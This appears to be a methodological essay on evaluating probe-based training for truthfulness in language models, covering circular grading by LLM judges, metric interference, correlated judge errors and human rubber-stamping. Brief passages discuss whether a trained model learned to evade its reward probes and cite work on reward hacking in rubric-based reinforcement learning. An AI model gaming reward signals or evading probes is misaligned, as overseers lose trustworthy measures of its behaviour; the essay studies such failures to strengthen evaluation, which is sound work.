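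First, Gemini searched the web before deciding whether a claim was true. Its verdict rested partly on evidence outside both the answer and Gemma's activations, so a confident tone was less likely to sway it. Search should also make some of Gemini's mistakes too unpredictable for the probe to learn, but it doesn't remove every pattern in them. There may be little online about a true claim concerning an obscure person, and Gemma's activations could well carry information about obscurity. The "insufficient information" label would catch some of these cases if Gemini used it correctly.

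Some verdicts also depend on interpretation. In a randomly chosen example, Gemma had written that men reject unfair offers in bargaining experiments more often than women do. The intervention produced a correction stating that research does not suggest this. Gemini searched, found mixed results, and graded the correction "Fixed". Another careful judge could have considered the correction as one-sided as the original claim.

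Second, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma during training, and Prasad and colleagues tested whether they still worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose among 32 interventions, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. In each case, Gemini judged about 55% of the correctly flagged claims to be resolved. This is decent evidence that the model didn't learn to evade the probes, though it has no bearing on mistakes the probes learned from Gemini.

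Third, the researchers manually reviewed more than 500 randomly sampled examples from the two labelling pipelines, one for checking claims and one for grading interventions. These included difficult cases such as ambiguous names, borderline claims, citations and claims that depended on distant context. For each example, the researchers repeated the check with their own web searches and assessed whether Gemini had marked out the claim sensibly and whether its label and explanation fitted the context.

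This was serious work, and it added evidence that didn't come from Gemini. However, Prasad and colleagues don't report how often they agreed with the labels. If they had found 25 errors in 500, the 95% interval for the error rate would have been about 3% to 7%, which is precise enough to be useful. They also don't report separate figures for the trained model's outputs, on which a judge can be much less accurate than on the original outputs. In addition, the reviewers were checking labels Gemini had already assigned, and people who start from a plausible answer may be slow to reject it.

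*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a smaller check but gives its result. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 randomly sampled evaluation steps, using the automated judge's own rubrics. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. Readers can compare that number with the gain in question, but it doesn't show the direction of the errors. It would be the same whether the judge was always 0.095 too generous or its errors cancelled out.

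#### What the 58% supports

On these 999 questions, as judged by Gemini, the full system left 58% fewer unresolved false claims per answer than the original model. This is a substantial reduction, and the web search and hand audit make it unlikely that the whole effect is an artefact, but it doesn't establish that the trained model alone is 58% more truthful. A retracted claim counts as resolved even though it stays in the answer, followed by a sentence that takes it back. The probes caught 56% of the false claims made with interventions in place. Of those caught, Gemma corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

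It is not known how much of the 58% would hold up under another judge. Finding out would require regrading saved answers from the original model, the trained model without interventions and the trained model with them. The new judge would need to have web search, have played no part in building the method and be given no information about which system wrote each answer. The three sets should be scored separately because the total could combine a reliable 10 points with an unreliable 13. The judge should also look for true claims that the model retracted, because if Gemini and the probe both wrongly marked a claim as false, retracting it would count as a success. Prasad and colleagues have published full answers and their evaluations online, so the regrading may not require any retraining.

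Human annotators have regraded probe-trained models on a small scale. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe to label which of two responses was better and trained models on those labels. A language model did the main grading. Four annotators who were not authors then compared 250 pairs of responses across three combinations of model and training method. With one training method, the probe-labelled model won 76.2% of comparisons against a model trained on the full set of 50,000 original labels. With another, it lost to the model trained on the original labels but clearly beat one trained on random labels. The automated grading had shown the same weakness in the second method, so in this case the annotators' results supported the original judge's.

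### Reference answers copied from the outputs

An audit can list a different judge at every stage and still miss a circular evaluation if the reference answers came from the outputs under test. Even if the grader compares every answer with the reference accurately, the output that supplied the reference has an advantage.

In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) examine a benchmark for spotting personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in 24,939 customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators independently marked nearly every text, and the benchmark's official reference was supposed to settle their disagreements. But many disagreements never went to a further reviewer. In those cases, the software kept the first annotator's version 98.7% of the time, and no published description of the benchmark mentioned this.

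An expert also marked a sample of 2,628 texts from scratch. Kulshreshtha and colleagues used this sample to score the two annotators as if they were competing systems. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reference | First annotator | Second annotator | First annotator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reference, 2,628 texts | 91.62 | 88.79 | 2.83 |
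| Expert's marks, 2,628 texts | 86.67 | 86.79 | −0.12 |

The official reference was identical to one annotator's marks on 94.9% of these texts, so each annotator was partly compared with their own marks, the first more often than the second. When Kulshreshtha and colleagues kept only the 135 texts whose reference was identical to neither annotator's marks, the lead fell from 2.83 points to −0.09.

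That is the result to expect from copying, but the 95% interval runs from −4.52 to 4.51, which includes both a lead of 2.83 points and a deficit of the same size. The 135 texts are also unusual, because they are the ones on which the reference matched neither person. Kulshreshtha and colleagues rightly treat this test as inconclusive. The comparison with the expert's marks is stronger, since it uses all 2,628 texts. Switching references changed the lead by 2.95 points, with an interval from 1.97 to 3.87. This shows that the choice of reference affected the comparison, but it can't separate copying from other differences between the two references.

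People produced the outputs here, so the effect may be larger or smaller for language models. But the same thing could easily happen in a probe evaluation. Researchers who need reference answers may have a model draft them and a person correct the drafts. Any errors the person misses will count in favour of the method under test if that method produced the draft. If the original model produced it, they will count against the method and make the gain look too small.

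Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend counting how often the reference exactly reproduces each output. The official reference matched the first annotator on 83.4% of texts and the second on 76.1%. This gap alone doesn't prove copying, because a better annotator should match a correct reference more often. But the expert's marks matched each annotator on about 70.5% of texts, showing no advantage for the first. The equivalent check in a probe evaluation is to have someone write new references for a random sample of questions, without having seen the outputs of the method or the original model, and then compare the match rates.

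## Choosing a second judge that makes different mistakes

Regrading the outputs with a second judge removes judge A's mistakes from the score only if the second judge doesn't make them too. The easiest option is to pick a judge with a different name. Machine translation is a good field for testing whether that is enough, because it has many automatic metrics and many human ratings to compare them with.

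### When a related metric confirms the gain

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use "metric interference" to describe evaluations that grade a system with the same metric that shaped it, or a related one. Like a judge's influence, the metric's influence can be direct (at test time) or indirect (through training).

Their example of direct interference is minimum Bayes risk decoding, a way of choosing one translation from several. The model writes N candidates. A metric that normally compares a translation with a human reference instead compares each candidate with all the others, treating each of those as a reference in turn. The method keeps the candidate with the highest average:

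average for h = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ M(h, h′)

Here M(h, h′) is the metric's score for candidate h against candidate h′, and the sum runs over all the other candidates. Suppose the metric scores three candidates in pairs, giving 0.8 to the first and second, 0.6 to the first and third, and 0.5 to the second and third. The first candidate wins with an average of 0.70, against 0.65 for the second and 0.55 for the third. The reasoning is that a translation close to most of what the model might have written is unlikely to be badly wrong. The metric is used here to choose among candidates, just as a probe is when it picks the best of N answers.

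Pombal and colleagues drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at each step and no metric plays any part. Two of the metrics, chrF and BLEU, count the character or word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. COMET, BLEURT and XCOMET are neural networks trained to predict translation quality. These are the average scores for English to Chinese:

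| Metric used to select | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |

COMET, BLEURT and chrF each gave their highest score to the translations they had selected. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points, a difference that would normally mean people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. A researcher using XCOMET as judge B would have confirmed the gain, but one using chrF would have reported a loss of 3.48 points. The true change in quality is probably between these two results. Human raters in several earlier studies did prefer translations selected this way, and chrF may be biased against them because it penalises any wording that differs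 from the reference.

BLEURT is a risky check on COMET because the two metrics correlate at 0.75 across individual translations. In three of the four translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, selecting translations with either metric raised the other's average score. In the fourth, selecting with BLEURT lowered the average COMET score slightly, from 87.22 to 87.06.

Even for English to Chinese, the scores of individual translations were distorted in a way the average didn't show. Pombal and colleagues compared the changes in chrF and COMET sentence by sentence. When they switched to a larger model and used no metric for selection, the two metrics moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. When they selected with COMET, COMET rose while chrF fell on about a third of sentences. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting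 with BLEURT instead of COMET distorted the COMET scores in a similar but weaker way.

Language-model judges had the same problem. For Chinese-to-English translation, selecting with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06. The score from a second judge, InstructScore, also improved slightly, from −6.07 to −5.99 (higher is better), but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with InstructScore gave the same pattern with the two judges' roles swapped, so each judge would have confirmed the other's gain.

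Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores. A Tower system that used COMET to select its translations entered a 2024 competition covering 11 language pairs. It ranked first on every pair by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

Indirect interference distorted the evaluation less. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma 2B on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, choosing the pairs either at random or by a metric's score. Metrics were again biased towards models trained on data selected with them, but most of the other metrics also gave those models higher scores than the one trained on random data. For example, selecting with COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57. The improvement was probably real, but the scores were not enough to determine which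 metric had selected the best data.

### Correcting the score with MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MINTADJUST, that estimates what the COMET score would have been without interference and needs no human labels. For each language pair, they scored Tower's greedy translations with COMET and four other metrics. They trained a random forest, which averages many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four. They then gave it the four scores for each translation under evaluation and used its prediction in place of the real COMET score. If selection has pushed a translation's COMET score up by 2 points without moving the other metrics, the prediction leaves those 2 points out.

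To test it, they compared each metric's ranking of systems with the human ranking in the 2024 competition, using every pair that included the COMET-selected system. They measured agreement with soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 when the metric and human rankings place the same system higher in every pair, with the same statistical confidence.

| Metric | All pairs | Pairs with the strongest systems |
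|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST tied with COMET overall and was slightly better among the strongest systems. It beat every existing metric and ensemble on five of the 11 language pairs. It improved to 0.866 on all pairs when it used only reference-based metrics as inputs and every other system's translations as training data. However, that was the best of 18 variants scored on the same test data, so some of the improvement may be luck.

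The table also shows that replacing COMET with another single metric would not have helped. XCOMET and MetricX ranked the systems no better than COMET, even though COMET had selected one system's translations. chrF, the metric least like COMET, ranked them worst by far. Judge B therefore has to be accurate as well as independent.

The same approach could work for a probe. Researchers would learn to predict judge A's score from several other judges' scores on ordinary outputs, then apply the prediction to the probe-based method's outputs. This would fail to the extent that the other judges share A's mistakes, because their scores would also be too high. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this limit for translation, where selecting with COMET also distorts the metrics used as inputs to the prediction.

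### Four candidates for judge B

#### A model from another family

A language model from another company is the most convenient judge B because it can grade almost any text. It is also cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 5,003 verdicts from each of three low-priced language models for roughly $2 to $20 per model, not counting web search.

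Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

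Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, which marked other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The relationship remained after accounting for each model's accuracy. This matters for probes because training on A's verdicts could move a model's answers towards A's, and a judge B that resembles A would then give that model higher scores too.

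Even a judge that works differently may make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. For the wrong verdicts in which one of these, Jev, was most confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these shared errors may reflect the human raters' habits. On most of the panels with graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower scores than the raters did, which could happen if the raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention.

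Judges from different model families can also make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment where each answer was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of these answers, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%.

#### A program that checks the outcome

A program that compares a final number with the right answer, or runs tests on code, is not affected by a confident tone. It still makes errors, but they may be biased in the opposite direction from a language model's. On one set of 500 mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

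The checker usually errs by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Rule-based checkers recognise on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), wrong rejections become more common as the model under test gets stronger. The checker could therefore make a real gain look smaller than it is.

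Tests of computer code more often err by accepting wrong answers, because they check only some of what the code should do. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 877 code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Running all of the developers' available tests showed that 68 of the changes were wrong. Automatically generated tests flagged 260 changes that behaved differently from the reference solution, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught. But different behavior is not always a fault. People who examined 77 of the flagged changes judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

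*UTBoost* (2025) examined SWE-bench tasks whose original tests were too weak. Extra tests showed that, of the changes that had passed the original tests for these tasks, 15.7% in the Verified set and 28.4% in the Lite set were wrong. Stricter tests can also reject correct changes. Wu and colleagues cite a project that wrote new tests for 500 tasks, then found that the tests for 53 of them required behaviour specific to the reference solution.

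A program can share judge A's mistakes if A wrote it. A model that misreads a task may write tests with the same misreading and then approve code that passes them. Wu and colleagues report on a system that wrote code with either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and checked it with tests generated by a language model. Of the changes that passed the generated tests, 21.8% of Claude's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed tests that the system had not seen. After the system used its own tests to revise the code, the shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. Any test that helped to choose or revise an output is part of the method and can't also serve as judge B.

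Running a program takes little effort, but writing good tests can take a lot of expert time. For most open-ended text, such as a long answer about history, no program can decide whether the claims are true.

#### A reference-based metric

A reference-based metric compares each output with an answer that someone wrote in advance. Writing the references takes a lot of work, but each comparison after that takes almost none. Simple metrics such as chrF share few of a language model's biases, but they are crude and, like exact string matching, penalise rewordings. Neural metrics handle rewordings better but may have learned the same biases as judge A. If judge A was given the same references, any errors in them will affect both judges.

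A good alternative is to have a language model check whether the output contains particular facts from trusted documents. Li, Liu and colleagues (*DoGMaTiQ*, 2026) built a system that turns source documents into questions and answers, then grades reports by how many of the questions they answer. They tested it against a known way of exploiting circular grading and found that using source documents with a model from a different family protected the scores.

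A high correlation with human judgments doesn't guarantee that a metric or judge can tell similar systems apart. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which an automatic judge and human assessors ranked 75 systems. The rank correlation was 0.89 across all 75 but only 0.51 among the best 20, because the weak systems were easy to tell apart and raised the overall correlation. A probe evaluation usually compares two versions of one model, which is closer to ranking the best 20 systems than to ranking all 75.

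#### People

People can look up sources, run code and notice that an answer is technically right but useless. They may still share errors with judge A, because a fluent, confident falsehood can fool both, and a model trained on human ratings may have learned the raters' weaknesses.

People also disagree. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 code changes, with five people judging each one. All five agreed on 118 of the changes (62%).

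Time is usually the main obstacle to using human judges. In an experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), online workers took an average of 54 seconds to label a short quotation by theme. At that speed, one person would need about 15 hours to label 1,000 items, and checking a fact usually takes much longer. People are therefore most useful for checking a sample, which also shows whether a faster judge B is good enough for the rest.

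### Measuring how many mistakes two judges share

Two accurate judges agree most of the time because both are usually right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Counting the answers both judges got wrong is more useful. This requires trusted labels, which the fact-checker supplied for the 1,000 evaluation answers in the running example. Judge A was wrong on 100 of them. Suppose judge B, a language model from another company, was wrong on 120.

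| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 828 | 72 | 900 |
| A wrong | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

If the mistakes were unrelated, both judges would be wrong on about 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 12 answers. In fact both are wrong on 48. The phi coefficient expresses this as a correlation, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same answers:

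φ = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the judges' error rates, and p_AB is the share of answers that both got wrong. For this table, φ = (0.048 − 0.012) / 0.0975 = 0.37. Overall agreement makes the problem look smaller. The judges give the same verdict on 87.6% of answers, compared with the 80.4% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

It helps to compare the judges separately on the false answers they pass and the true answers they fail. Judge A passed 60 false answers and failed 40 true ones. Suppose B also passed 40 of those false answers, but failed only 8 of those true ones. B would be a good check on whether the method withholds true answers that A fails, but a poor check on whether it keeps false answers that A passes.

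Two judges sometimes make the same mistake because the answer is hard to judge. Suppose 200 of the answers are hard, and A is wrong on 70 of these and B on 80. If their mistakes were otherwise unrelated, both would be wrong on about 200 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 28 hard answers. On the 800 easy answers, A is wrong on 30 and B on 40, which adds about 1.5 joint errors. Difficulty therefore accounts for about 30 of the 48 joint errors, and the other 18 or so suggest a more specific shared weakness. All 48 still matter when B is used to check a gain, because B misses the mistake whatever its cause.

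By the covariance formula given earlier, B overstates the gain if its errors correlate with the probe's score. Researchers with trusted labels can also measure this correlation, which is a more direct check.

The sample must contain enough of A's errors to estimate how often B repeats them. In the example, B repeated 48 of A's 100 errors, and the 95% interval for that share runs from about 38% to 58%. A sample of 100 answers would contain only about ten of A's errors. If B repeated five of them, the interval would run from about 24% to 76%. As with any check of judge A, the sample should also include outputs from the finished method.

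Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured phi for pairs of models drawn from nine language models made by seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average phi was 0.39. Models from the same company were only slightly more correlated with each other than models from different companies, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest phi, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

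A standard formula from survey statistics turns the average phi into a number of effectively independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

With an error correlation of 0.391, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. Asking the models to reason first made their errors more alike, with an average phi of 0.46.

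Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority views. Even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes. Human panels provided 4.0 to 5.8, but that estimate comes from simulated panels of ten drawn from the pooled human labels. For a probe evaluation, adding one judge with a different source of evidence is likely to help more than adding several language models.

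### An audit of 18 models

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the errors two models share predict how leniently one judges the other. It covers 18 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

They began with 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Their first measure, the Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI), counts how often two models fail together beyond what the difficulty of the questions predicts. For each question, they took the share of the other 16 models that failed as its difficulty, then estimated how likely each model in the pair was to fail at that difficulty. The index is an average over questions:

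BEI = average of a × (F − p₁ × p₂)

Here a is the share of the other models that answered correctly, F is 1 if both models in the pair failed and 0 otherwise, and p₁ and p₂ are their estimated chances of failing. Suppose 75% of the other models answered correctly and the two models' estimated chances of failing were 0.2 and 0.3. If both failed, the question adds 0.75 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.71 to the total before averaging. Otherwise, it subtracts 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.045. Multiplying by a gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising.

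The second measure, Cumulative Information Gain (CIG), uses only the questions that both models got wrong and is based on whether they chose the same wrong option. A match counts for more when fewer of the other models chose that option.

The audit found dependence between models in the same family, notably the Llama models, and between recent models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did not investigate the cause. Possible causes include shared training data and training on other models' outputs.

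Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini then judged the models' answers to 1,000 other questions, in law and business. Kuai and colleagues measured over-endorsement as the judge's overall precision minus its precision on one model's answers. If 90% of the answers a judge approves are correct overall, but only 80% of those from one model are, the over-endorsement for that model is 10 percentage points. They repeated the test on MATH-500, a set of math problems, without re-estimating BEI or CIG. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and over-endorsement.

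| Measure of dependence | Law and business | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| BEI | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| CIG | 0.52 | 0.46 |

A judge therefore tended to be more lenient towards models that shared its unusual mistakes, while ordinary correlation hardly predicted this. However, the result for BEI on MATH-500 depends heavily on the weight for easy questions. The correlation drops from 0.44 to 0.03 without the weight, and to 0.28 with the weight squared. Over-endorsement is also an imperfect measure, because a model that gives fewer correct answers will usually have lower precision even if the judge treats every model alike.

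Kuai and colleagues also tried giving less weight to judges that depended on the model under test or on each other. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a simple majority vote to 88.2%. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so accounting for dependence added only about 0.1 percentage points. Measures of dependence are more useful for choosing judge B than for improving a panel of similar judges.

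### Why people should label before they see a verdict

Measuring shared mistakes requires trusted labels, which often come from people. A common shortcut is to show people judge A's verdict and ask them to correct it if they disagree. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that this leads to rubber-stamping, because reviewers who see the machine's answer before forming their own tend to accept it under time pressure.

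Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found that a language model appeared significantly more accurate when they graded it against labels people made after seeing its suggestions than against labels made without them. They recruited 410 people to label quotations from community discussions, with five people labelling each quotation. The suggestions didn't save time, but people adopted many of them and felt more confident. The task was subjective, with several reasonable answers to many items, so the effect may be smaller for factual questions.

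Reviewers don't reliably catch the worst errors either. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people could adjust an algorithm's predictions of how well others had performed. They adjusted 60% of the predictions with the largest errors and 64% of the rest, and their corrections to the largest errors were smaller on average.

People who record their own judgment before seeing AI advice are somewhat less likely to be misled by it. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios with AI advice, half of it deliberately wrong. One group answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, while another saw the advice first. When the advice was wrong, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that answered first. When it was right, they were 0.82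 times as high (95% interval 0.60 to 1.13). Answering first could therefore modestly reduce accuracy when the advice is right, because people who have committed to an answer may resist good advice. In Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, wrong AI support also affected people's judgments of criminal defendants.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* gives some evidence for the shortcut of having people check a model's labels instead of labelling without them. In that 2025 study, two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 pieces of text, and their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. Labelling without the model's answers took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly, so the researchers went back to checking the model's labels. But with two people and 40 texts, the comparison could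 easily miss a substantial effect. The extra time is also manageable if people label only a sample.

For a blind check in the running example, the researchers would draw a random sample of answers from both the original model and the finished method, shuffle them, and remove anything that identified their source. At least two annotators would label each answer independently. They would see the question and the answer and could search the web, but would not see the probe's score or either judge's verdict. The researchers would then compare these labels with A's and B's verdicts before using B to regrade the full set.

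Showing annotators the model's verdicts after they have finished labelling can still be useful. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project that did this, and the model found some examples that people had missed. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. For true-or-false labels, though, if only disagreements are reviewed, any human label that changes will change to match the model's, and mistakes that both made are never reviewed. Researchers should therefore keep the original labels and recheck a random sample of the cases where people and the model agreed.

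Dietz points out that people labelling blind still find it hard to give a long answer a single score, and that they get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go. In her prototype, an expert reads anonymous outputs in random order and notes which facts a good answer must contain, should contain or should avoid. A language model may tidy the wording of these notes but may not add to them. It then searches every output for the listed facts and shows the matching passages for the expert to check. Dietz describes the tool but doesn't test whether it produces better labels. The expert's criteria don't depend on judge A, but the matching still relies on a language model, so that model should not be A.

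## Scoring the probe itself against labels it did not learn

The probe in the running example has an AUROC of 0.90, but that only measures how well it predicts the marks of judge A, which also supplied its training labels. Before examining how using the probe affects the model's outputs, researchers can check how well it identifies false answers when a different judge decides which answers are false.

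The probe may have learned A's mistakes. A detector can also share mistakes with the labels it is scored against without having trained on them, and answer length is a well-documented cause.

### How length makes a detector look good

Many studies of hallucination detectors use ROUGE-L to mark answers true or false. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears, in the same order, in both the answer and a reference answer. The score, F1, combines precision (the sequence's share of the answer's words) and recall (its share of the reference's words). Studies commonly mark an answer false if it scores below 0.3.

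*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". A model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The shared sequence is one word long, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule marks the answer false. An answer of n words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), so every such answer of six words or more fails, even when it is correct. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes" and passes.

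Suppose half of 1,000 answers are long and half are short, and half of each group are true. The metric labels every long answer false and every short one correctly, so it labels 750 answers false and 250 true. A detector that gives long answers a score of 1 and short ones a score of 0 has an AUROC of (500 + 250/2) / 750 = 0.83 against these labels, but 0.50 against the true labels.

*The Illusion of Progress* tested real detectors on the answers of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to about 11,600 questions from three datasets. None of the detectors had been trained on correctness labels. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words. Semantic entropy samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Eigenscore and eRank measure how varied the model's activations are. The researchers scored each detector twice, first with ROUGE-L labels and then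 with labels from GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer with the reference. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Answer length is the best detector in the table when scored against ROUGE-L's labels. ROUGE-L labelled only 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while GPT-4o mini labelled 39.0% correct, so at least four in five of the answers that GPT-4o mini accepted had failed the overlap rule. Eigenscore and eRank correlated with length at 0.89 and 0.80 for Mistral, which helps explain why they looked so good. In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content, and the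 AUROC on NQ-Open against ROUGE-L's labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% fall for perplexity, but this is the drop divided by the lower score. As a share of the original 0.852, the fall is 31%. Since chance is 0.5, though, perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. This was also the worst case among the detectors studied. For Llama on the same questions, perplexity's score barely changed (0.709 to 0.700), and on trivia questions semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832. The gap also narrowed when the prompt included five examples of short answers, with Eigenscore's average fall for Mistral shrinking from 0.16 to 0.07.

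Wrong answers do tend to be longer, so length isn't purely an artefact. With the five examples in the prompt and GPT-4o mini's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. A length baseline is therefore worth including whichever judge supplies the labels.

Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to check GPT-4o mini. Against their labels, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.83 and ROUGE-L had 0.57. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which GPT-4o mini and ROUGE-L disagreed, so the check is a good test of which to prefer but a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o mini is wrong on ordinary answers.

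### One judge for training and another for testing

A trained probe is more exposed to this problem than the detectors above. If ROUGE-L had labelled the training answers, training would have rewarded the probe for detecting length. The basic remedy is to use one judge for the training labels and another for the test labels.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, used a separate judge to test a detector that samples 20 answers to a question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. They trained a small text encoder to recognise when two answers state the same fact. The encoder reads the answers' text rather than the model's activations, so it isn't a probe, but its training similarly depends on a judge. Qwen2.5-32B marked the training answers correct or incorrect, and Llama-3.1-70B marked the test answers. The test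 questions and answering models also differed from those used in training. The best version of the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

Hoche and colleagues say they had no specific reason to expect a dependency between the two sets of labels, and that using distinct judges removes it "by construction". Distinct judges do remove dependence on a single judge, but the two models could still make the same mistakes, and both relied on reference answers that may have contained errors. The researchers didn't repeat the evaluation with Qwen's labels, so the size of the effect in their case is unknown.

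In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained five probes on one judge's verdicts. Llama-2-7B answered questions about short passages, including some questions that the passage did not answer, and Mistral-7B judged whether the passage supported each answer. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.858 on 5,000 held-out answers.

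They don't name the labels behind that result, but Mistral's verdict is the primary label in their main experiments, so the 0.858 most likely measures agreement with the training judge on new answers. They report no human labels and no second judge model. They did store a rule-based label for each answer, which checks for the reference in the text, then for similar wording, and requires the model to abstain when the passage has no answer. Scoring the probes against that label too would require no new judging. The rule also has faults, but at least it wouldn't mark a long answer wrong if the answer contained the reference.

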